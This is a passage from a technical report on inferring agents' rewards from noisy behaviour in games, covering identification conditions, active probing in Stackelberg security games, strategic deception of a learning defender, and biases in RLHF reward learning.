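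| Rival | Left in A | Left in B | Average bonus in A | Average bonus in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 75% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 2 | 3 |

The bonus is equally large in both states against the first two rivals. Row therefore has no reason to prefer either state, whatever the rules for moving between them, and the observer sees no sign of the bonus. Against the third rival, Row gains by moving to B, so the bonus shows up in Row's choices. No rival could have exposed the bonus in a one-shot game, because Row could not have acted on it. Observing games over time can therefore reveal something about what an agent would like others to do.

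The same reasoning gives the number of rivals an observer needs. Let M be the number of states and K the number of separate ways in which rivals' actions can affect the reward. If the observer assumes nothing, K is the number of combinations of rivals' actions. A hidden bonus of this kind has MK values. Each rival policy, meaning a set of choice probabilities for every state, exposes the bonus unless its average is the same in all M states, which amounts to M − 1 conditions. A bonus that is the same everywhere can never be exposed. So the number of policies must be at least

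(MK − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up.

Liu and Lin prove that this many is also enough, if the policies are suitably chosen and the observer sees them under two suitable sets of rules.

The smallest case has two states and two actions for each player, so Row has eight rewards and the formula gives three rival policies. Each rival policy gives one log-odds per state, so three policies under one set of rules give six equations and leave two combinations of the rewards unknown. A second set of rules brings the total to twelve equations, of which seven are independent, and only a constant added to all eight rewards remains unknown.

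Assumptions about rivals can greatly reduce the data an observer needs. With five rivals who are each either in or out of a market, and at least 32 states, an observer who assumes nothing needs 33 policies. Seven are enough if each active rival changes the reward by its own fixed amount for each state and action. Such a restriction can also make the second set of rules unnecessary, because a shaping bonus would usually make the reward depend on rivals in a way the restriction forbids. The observer may then need to see more rivals under the single set of rules.

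These results assume that the distribution of the shocks is known, which fixes the scale. They also require the agent's rewards, discounting and shocks to be the same in every environment. Liu and Lin relax the assumption that the observer knows the discount factor by showing that small randomised payments can reveal it.

### Rivals who are nearly alike

Three rivals who play Left with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the rank condition, so with unlimited data they would identify the rewards just as well as three very different rivals would. With a limited amount of data, observing them is almost useless, as it was for the partner who played Left 32.3 per cent of the time.

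Liu and Lin calculate how quickly the information disappears as rivals' policies get closer together. If the effects of different rivals on the reward add up, making the policies ten times closer together requires about a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy. If the reward depends on what two rivals do jointly, it requires about ten thousand times as much. Joint effects need more data because rivals with independent shocks choose independently. If the probability of being active rises by 0.1 for each of two rivals, the part of their joint behaviour that can reveal a joint effect changes by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The observer can't get round this by changing the rules, however many new sets they try.

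A simulation with one rival and 2,000 markets illustrates the simpler case. As the differences between the rival's policies shrank by a factor of 20, the interval estimate for a reward that depended on the rival widened from 0.30 to 8.77. The interval for a reward that didn't depend on the rival stayed about 0.11 wide.

Liu and Lin then check whether real data contain enough variation, using American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of these combinations, so American was rarely observed without its rival. To get variation in Southwest's policy, Liu and Lin divide the data into six groups by period and length of route.

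The rank calculation classifies some of Southwest's effects on American's rewards as identified. But even for the best measured of these effects, the interval is 52.7 log-odds wide, while American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 would take roughly 35 times as much information. The data are also consistent with American ignoring Southwest completely.

The true position may be worse. Liu and Lin divided the data in five ways, and in three of them Southwest's behaviour differed between groups by no more than chance would produce. Some of the remaining differences may reflect different kinds of route in each group rather than a different rival policy facing American on comparable routes. Liu and Lin present the exercise as a check on the data, not as an estimate of American's rewards, and anyone planning to infer rewards from competitors' behaviour could run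 the same check first.

### Probing a noisy agent

An observer who takes part in the game can create the variation instead of waiting for it. The usual setting is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The game between rangers and poachers at the start of the report is an example.

A leader learns a follower's payoffs more easily when the follower makes mistakes. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one of the follower's two actions is worth 0.9 and the other 1, whatever the leader does. A perfect follower never takes the worse action, so the leader never learns that it is nearly as good. A logit follower with a precision of 7.6, a value estimated from experiments with people, takes the worse action 32 per cent of the time, and the leader can infer the difference in value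 from that frequency.

In this example the difference matters a lot to the leader. When the follower takes the worse action, the leader gets 100 from its first action and −99 from its second. When the follower takes the better one, the leader gets 0.9 and 1.1. The second action is best against a perfect follower, but against the logit follower it loses about 31 on average, while the first action gains about 32.

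Wu and colleagues prove that if the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities, m different strategies are enough to recover the follower's rewards, up to constants that don't affect the follower's choices. The number doesn't depend on how many actions the follower has, because every additional action brings an additional log-odds each time. In a 10 × 10 game, ten strategies give 90 log-odds for 90 unknown differences. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number of observations it needs is of the order of

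m ln(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower actions, ρ is the probability of the rarest response, ε is λ times the tolerated average error in the rewards, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For perfect followers, the known methods can need a number that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

In the simplest version of the method, the leader plays each of its actions many times. This works badly if the follower is too precise. If Column always plays Left, Row's log-odds are 9 and Row plays Down about once in 8,100 rounds. Wu and colleagues therefore added a step in which the leader switches to a random mixture whenever the follower nearly always gives the same response. In simulations on randomly generated games, this helped with precise followers, but less so as precision rose further. Learning from very noisy followers was also slow.

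The simulated followers chose actions according to the logit formula, and the leader knew λ. Rewards inferred from rare mistakes can be badly wrong if real errors don't follow that formula.

### Choosing the most informative probe

Rangers who watch poachers respond to a single patrol may be unable to plan a better one, even with unlimited data. Bergerault and colleagues prove this with a pair of games, which we can illustrate with two kinds of poacher. The rangers divide their time equally between north and south, and the poachers stay at home on half of all days. Patrols in the north deter the first kind of poacher and patrols in the south encourage them, while the second kind responds in the opposite way. Under the equal patrol, the two effects cancel for both kinds, so they behave identically.

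Suppose the poachers' precision is 4, and staying at home is better for the first kind by q − 0.5, where q is the share of time the rangers spend in the north. For the second kind, it is better by 0.5 − q. If the rangers guess the kind correctly and move entirely to the right side, poachers stay at home 88 per cent of the time. If they guess wrong, poachers stay at home 12 per cent of the time. Watching the equal patrol for longer cannot improve on a guess, because both kinds behave the same under it, but a few weeks of patrolling mostly in the north would show which kind the poachers are. For any single patrol, there is a pair of games that it cannot tell apart in this way.

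Their algorithm chooses patrols for what they will reveal. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Before collecting any data, find a mixture of the leader's actions that would give some information about every combination of weights that could affect the follower's choices.
2. Play this mixture for a warm-up period and record the responses.
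3. Find the weights that make all the recorded responses most likely.
4. Using those weights, calculate how much each possible leader strategy would add to what is already known, and play the one that would add most.
5. Record the response and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

Step 4 uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation is expected to narrow an estimate. This information is large when the follower's likely responses differ a lot in their features and none is close to certain. Suppose the observer in the Row and Column game has already seen many plays against the original Column. If the observer's current estimates are accurate, the most informative next partner is one who never plays Left. Each play against that partner gives about 31 times as much information about what remains unknown as a play against a partner who plays Left half the time.

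Bergerault and colleagues measure success by how much the leader loses by planning with the inferred weights instead of the true ones. They prove that no algorithm can do better than a certain rate. With d at least 32 and K observations, where K is at least 4d, there is a game in which every algorithm loses on average at least

(1/44) × (the leader's largest reward) × √(d/K)

for some follower. Their own algorithm's loss also shrinks like 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so its dependence on the amount of data is essentially the best possible. The match is less clear for the number of features. The guarantee they prove in detail grows in proportion to d, not √d. They also state a version for the average loss that grows like √d, but averaging the detailed guarantee would not by itself remove the extra factor.

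The guarantee also requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with the follower's precision, because a precise follower rarely makes mistakes. But in the experiments, a short warm-up or none was enough.

The algorithm takes the precision λ as known. Because of the scale ambiguity, a wrong value for λ rescales the inferred rewards but does not change the predicted responses, so the best patrol stays the same. The error would matter if the rangers wanted to know how large a payment would keep poachers at home. The assumption that precision is the same under every patrol is harder to drop, because a change in precision between patrols would look like a difference in reward.

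The main experiment simulated poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark built from recorded elephant movements. The park was a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible places, and the rangers chose among 23 patrols of ten steps each. The poachers' true reward gave a weight of 1 to the value of a place, −2/3 to that value multiplied by how much of the patrol's coverage fell there, and 0 to coverage alone. The poachers' precision was about 2.2.

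After 1,600 poacher actions, the active algorithm planned patrols about as well as or better than every alternative, on average over 50 runs. The alternatives included choosing patrols at random and observing how poachers responded to an already optimal patrol. The algorithm's advantage over the methods that used a fixed optimal patrol was clearer when the researchers used the inferred rewards to plan for ten other goals, such as protecting particular areas. This fits the theory, since new goals call for patrols unlike the fixed one. But the poachers were simulated logit agents with the features and precision that the algorithm assumed, so the experiment shows that choosing observations well helps when the model is right.

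Active choice helps most when few of the leader's actions are informative. In another simulated game, only the leader's first action affected the follower's reward. That action gave the leader an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for any other. But a leader who thought the follower was choosing at random would expect only 0.5 from it and avoid it. The algorithm quickly identified the first action as better. Methods that chose strategies at random took much longer, and the gap grew with the number of uninformative actions.

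### Agents who respond to being probed

Probing usually means protecting fewer elephants, because the most informative patrol is rarely the one that protects the most. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose a method that weighs the leader's losses while learning against the information it gains. They prove that the estimates and the leader's strategy eventually become correct when both sides have quadratic cost functions, but don't say how many rounds this takes.

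Changing the leader's strategy frequently can also make the data less reliable. These methods assume that the follower knows the leader's current strategy, but Wu and colleagues point out that followers may misjudge a randomised one. A poacher who hasn't yet noticed a new patrol strategy is still responding to the old one, and the observer will attribute the difference to the poacher's rewards.

A more serious problem arises if the agent realises why it is being probed. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker values the first target at 3 and the second at 1. A defender who knew this would keep the guard at the first target three quarters of the time and lose 0.25 on average. If the attacker instead always behaves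 as if both targets were worth 1, the defender divides the guard's time equally and loses 0.5 on average, while the attacker's average gain doubles from 0.75 to 1.5.

The defender could not detect the pretence by testing the attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would behave the same way. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by leading the defender to the strategy that is safest against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that strategy without observing anything. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) extends the analysis to Stackelberg games in general, and shows that a follower can efficiently compute which false rewards to imitate. Both papers consider followers who imitate perfect choice, but a follower could presumably also imitate the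 mistakes of a logit agent with different rewards.

The defender can reduce the incentive to pretend by committing in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the example, it could announce that whenever the best plan appears to be an equal split, it will guard the second target slightly less than that. An attacker who keeps up the pretence must then attack the second target and gains only about 0.5, less than it would by being honest. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an algorithm for the leader that reacts as little as possible to each response. The follower then gains less by misleading the leader, but the leader learns more slowly.

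Commitment doesn't always make learning worthwhile. A seller who deals repeatedly with a patient buyer whose valuation never changes can't earn more by adjusting the price than by offering the best single price every time, because the buyer can refuse good offers to bring later prices down. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, argue that this result is an exception. They prove that in games with randomly drawn rewards, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible kinds of follower grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. The leader must know how likely each kind is and be able to commit to its future behaviour. Without commitment, followers have reason to hide what they can do, just as workers may hold back if good output this month would raise next month's target.

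## What goes wrong when errors are read as objectives?

An observer who can't probe the agents or change the game has to guess how much of their behaviour is error. The observer can guess wrong and still predict play in similar games, but the same wrong guess can lead an assistant to act against the people it is supposed to help.

### Predicting the same agents again

In the lopsided matching pennies game, suppose an observer has seen Row play several partners but assumes that Row's precision is 0.5 instead of 1. Because of the scale ambiguity, the observer infers prizes of 18 and 2 instead of 9 and 1, but still correctly predicts Row's play against a new partner. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single agents, provided that the rescaled reward stays within the method's limits on reward size.

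Predictions go wrong when Row's errors change but its objective doesn't. Suppose Row practises until its precision is 2, a level the observer has measured in other experienced players. Against the original Column, Row's log-odds of Up over Down double from 2.13 to 4.26, so Row plays Down 1.4 per cent of the time. The observer thinks Row's precision has quadrupled, and so predicts that Row will play Down only 0.02 per cent of the time. Another observer, who had attributed Row's choices of Down to a love of variety, would expect practice to change nothing and predict 10.6 per cent.

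Higher stakes can mislead an observer in a similar way. Suppose both prizes double, but Row's precision falls by a factor of 1.4. Row then plays Up 95.3 per cent of the time, rather than the 98.6 per cent that a fixed precision implies. An observer who assumes a fixed precision would conclude that the doubled prizes are worth only 1.4 times as much to Row, and so mistake less careful play for a declining interest in money. Predicting the effect of a new incentive is risky for the same reason. The ethical theory of voting, for example, implied a voucher eleven times as large as the other theories did.

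### Acting for one person, and for two

An assistant that acts for one person can usually tolerate a wrong precision, because the error tends only to rescale the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include multiplication by a positive number among the changes to a reward function that never affect which of two policies is better.

In a game, however, an assistant can understand a person's objective perfectly and still harm them by correcting their errors. Suppose Row's choices of Down are mistakes, and an assistant prevents them by always playing Up. Row gains about 0.23 per round while Column plays as before. But once Column responds, it plays Left 26.9 per cent of the time instead of 31.3, and Row's average reward falls to 2.42, below the 2.59 Row earned while making mistakes.

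When an assistant acts for two people, the scale of their rewards matters too. Suppose A has a precision of 2 and B has a precision of 0.5, but the assistant assumes 1 for both when it infers their rewards from their past choices. It now considers an option that raises A's reward by 1 and lowers B's by 3.

| | True reward | Precision | Would choose the option | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
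| A | +1 | 2 | 88% | +2 |
| B | −3 | 0.5 | 18% | −1.5 |
| Total | −2 | | | +0.5 |

The assistant doubles A's stakes, halves B's, and accepts the option. It would accept any option in which B lost less than four times what A gained, because A is four times as precise. Assuming a different shared precision would not help, since that would rescale both inferred rewards by the same factor. If practice makes people more precise, an assistant like this will favour whoever has had the most practice.

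The example assumes that a unit of reward means the same for A as for B. If rewards can't be compared across people, there is no true total for the assistant to get wrong, but it also has no basis for adding up the rewards it inferred.

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually pool the comparisons and fit one reward function to them with the logit formula. If half the comparisons came from A and half from B, the option would win 53 per cent of the time and get the higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between people can bias the inferred reward. It adds that developers have to choose a target, such as the average reward, the reward of a subgroup, or a separate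 reward for each person.

One remedy is to estimate how precise each person is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets precision vary with the person's circumstances and even be negative for people who tend to prefer worse answers. But the method assumes that everyone has the same underlying reward function. A and B want opposite things, so to fit their choices about this option alone, the method would have to give one of them a negative precision. If that were B, it would treat a serious objection as a mistake.

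Another remedy is to record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. In its tests, estimates from choices alone kept a bias caused by differences between people, while estimates that also used response times did as well as if the threshold had been known. The method measures what people want overall by the average speed at which evidence builds up. This treats people fairly only if the same speed corresponds to the same amount of reward for everyone, which is much like assuming that they all have the same precision.

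### Mistakes that repeat

A repeated mistake can look like an objective, as with the footballer who kept shooting. In an essay in the Alignment Forum's *Value Learning* sequence, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine an algorithm that infers someone's goals from what they type. If the person keeps forgetting passwords and having to reset them, the algorithm might infer that they intend to keep resetting passwords. The essay also describes someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk.

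Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a case in which the same model makes both kinds of mistake. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it lowers her total reward by 1, and finishing it adds R, which the observer doesn't know. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice leaves it until the last day.

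The first model assumed that Alice was rational apart from logit noise, and estimated R and the amount of noise together. After she had put the task off for six days, the model assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that she didn't care much about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate of R returned to slightly above its prior value, because the model now attributed all her behavior to noise. It had mistaken her procrastination for an objective, and then treated the best evidence of what she wanted as noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

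Deliberate variety can also be mistaken for noise. Someone who drives to work nine days out of ten and cycles on the tenth for the exercise looks like a logit agent whose utility is higher for driving by ln 9, or about 2.2. An assistant that relied on this estimate would book the car every day.

Accurate predictions offer limited protection against such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions. A model that includes the real goal could predict all of them, but a small fault elsewhere in it might bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and the observer would then prefer the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the right goal to also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the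 task. However, they point out that language models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words had long predicted text better than models built on its grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

In RLHF, systematic errors go into the reward function that the language model learns to maximise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this is likely when raters' condition pushes their judgements in a consistent direction. In its example, the bias raises the probability of preferring one answer from 50 to 53 per cent, which is a reward difference of 0.12 under the logit formula. This difference is small, but a system that always picked the answer with the higher reward would pick this one every time, even though raters prefer it only 53 per cent of the time.

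A similar problem arises when users approve of answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that standard training makes this worse by treating the user as always right, which teaches language models to repeat the user's assumptions.

Developers can try to find the biased judgements and give them less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a bias, and assigns lower precision to judgements that are more likely to be biased. This improved the inferred rewards even with imperfect estimates, though someone still has to decide what counts as a bias.

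### Experiments with wrong models of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound allows for any planner, however irrational. Other researchers have studied how much harm more ordinary mismatches do. The studies below all concern single agents.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer that treated biased people as merely noisy inferred their rewards so poorly that it could do better by ignoring their behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs. In a separate grid environment, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer that assumes the person can see both will conclude that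 the distant reward isn't much larger.

The observer could avoid this with an imperfect model of the agent. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave much better results than assuming the agent's errors were random. A model that assumed one kind of short-sightedness could even work for an agent with another kind.

Biases also helped the observer when it modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all four. The observer's log loss, which is lower when the observer gives the true reward a higher probability, was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The log loss fell to 0.690 because, as with logit mistakes, behaviour varied more with the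 reward.

Overestimating an agent's precision seems to be more harmful than underestimating it. In simulations and a study with human users, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimates can severely damage reward inference. Fitting the precision to data helped even when people's errors were systematic. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested four levels of precision in grid environments, from random to optimal behaviour. With little data, the method worked best when it assumed a lower precision than the true one.

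A wrong precision only rescales the inferred reward if that reward is free to take any size. Suppose instead that the observer knows one of two options is better by exactly 2, but not which. The person's precision is 0.5, so they choose the better option 73 per cent of the time. There is a 16 per cent chance that they pick the worse option in exactly two of three choices. After seeing those choices, an observer who assumed the true precision would favour the wrong option at odds of 2.7 to 1, while one who assumed a precision of 5 would favour it at 22,000 to 1. Assuming too low a precision would only make the observer learn more slowly.

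Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general relationship between errors in the model of a person's behaviour and errors in the inferred reward. They first proved that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour and still produce a squared error in the reward of more than half the largest possible. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which real biases are unlikely to do.

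The second result is more encouraging. The expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the assumed and true behaviour, if both are strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. The constant c measures how sharply the data distinguish between rewards, and the guarantee is weak when c is small. For a logit choice between two actions, c is the smallest value of λ²P(1 − P) over the possible rewards, where P is the probability of one of the actions. It can therefore be very small if the agent would hardly ever make a mistake under one of those rewards.

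Hong and colleagues then tested this relationship in three grid environments and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged how their actions worked or were still learning the game. Small errors in the assumed model of behaviour produced small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played.

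The test with real people was fairly easy because the observer had only one number to infer, and because the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of a policy trained to imitate the players, which was also their standard for true human behaviour. Someone improving a model of human behaviour without knowing the answer may fix one fault but leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

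Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies in the same order. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state, then for some rewards the distance between the inferred and true rewards is about 0.5 or more. An error in the discount factor matters because shaping bonuses that cancel out exactly under one discount factor don't quite cancel under another, and if the bonuses are large enough, what remains can outweigh the rest of the reward. An error about how actions change the state matters because a reward can depend on which state comes next. Raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for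 another may leave the average unchanged under one set of probabilities but not under another.

Skalse and Abate also report that an error in the precision does no harm, but their measure doesn't depend on the scale of rewards. The assistant acting for A and B made no mistake by that measure, because it ranked every option correctly for each of them separately.

The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, and bound the average error in its parameters. Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible rewards. They prove that a tiny change in behaviour can completely reverse the inferred reward, because two people who want opposite things, but hardly care about them, behave almost identically. Mistaking one for the other is a total failure on a scale that ignores how much is at stake, but it would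 do little harm to either person. The worst cases for the discount factor are more worrying, though Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might remove them.

### When one agent's errors distort another's reward

In a game, an observer who misreads one player's errors can infer the wrong reward for another player, even one whose errors the observer understands. Suppose Column in the lopsided matching pennies game is careless, with a precision of 0.5, while Row's precision is still 1. In equilibrium, Row plays Up 94.8 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 39.0 per cent of the time. The observer knows everything except Row's larger prize, R, and Column's precision, which the observer wrongly thinks is also 1.

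If the observer puts Column's observed rate of Left into Row's equation, the mistake about Column does no damage:

0.390R − 0.610 = 2.90, so R = 9.

If the observer instead looks for the R that makes both players' behaviour most likely under the assumed model, the estimate is about 11.5. A Column with a precision of 1 would play Left less than 30 per cent of the time against this Row, which would make Up less rewarding than it really was. To explain why Row still plays Up so often, the observer has to infer a larger prize, so Column's errors raise the estimate of Row's reward.

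Statisticians have studied this problem in models made of connected parts, called modules. *Better together?* (2017) explains that estimating all the modules jointly works best when they are all correct, but when information flows both ways, a fault in one makes the whole model wrong. *Cutting Feedback in Misspecified Copula Models* (2023) adds that this can give misleading estimates even of quantities in a correct module. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) reviews a common remedy, which is to "cut the feedback" so that a suspect module can't influence the estimates from a trusted one. Using Column's observed play in Row's equation does something similar.

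An error about one player's precision is harder to isolate when the players share a reward table. Suppose that in a zero-sum game Row wins 3 from Column if they play Up and Left, 1 if they play Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Row's precision, or how strongly its choices depend on the stakes, is 1. Column's is 0.5, but the observer assumes 1 for both. Column responds to the stakes only half as strongly as the observer expects, so the observer infers smaller stakes. But the same stakes must also fit Row's play, and the only rewards that fit both players are 1.21 and 0.09, instead of 3 and 1.

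The inferred ratio is about 14 to 1 instead of the true 3 to 1, even though the inferred rewards fit the observed behaviour exactly. They also give wrong predictions for Row, whose precision the observer had right. Against a partner who always played Right, Row would play Up 27 per cent of the time, but the inferred rewards imply 48 per cent. The observer could ignore Column's choices, but would then have only one equation for two unknown rewards. In a larger game with few features, the observer would have enough equations to detect that something was wrong, or to estimate a separate precision for each player.

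Concern for others also connects the players' rewards. In the earlier example of two chefs, an observer misjudged their altruism by assuming they were equally precise. If the inferred rewards are wrong, an observer who uses them to plan against someone, as the rangers do in the study by Bergerault and colleagues, may also choose a poor strategy.

Research on several agents has only begun to address these problems. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on how errors in estimating the agents' joint behaviour and the rules of the game from limited data affect the inferred rewards, but the bound does not cover agents' mistakes that are misread as objectives. Virk and colleagues tested wrong temperatures only with players who shared the same true temperature, so their tests did not cover this problem either. Villin and Dimitrakakis, whose method tolerates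 small gaps between observed play and logit responses, say it is unclear whether such gaps capture human irrationality.
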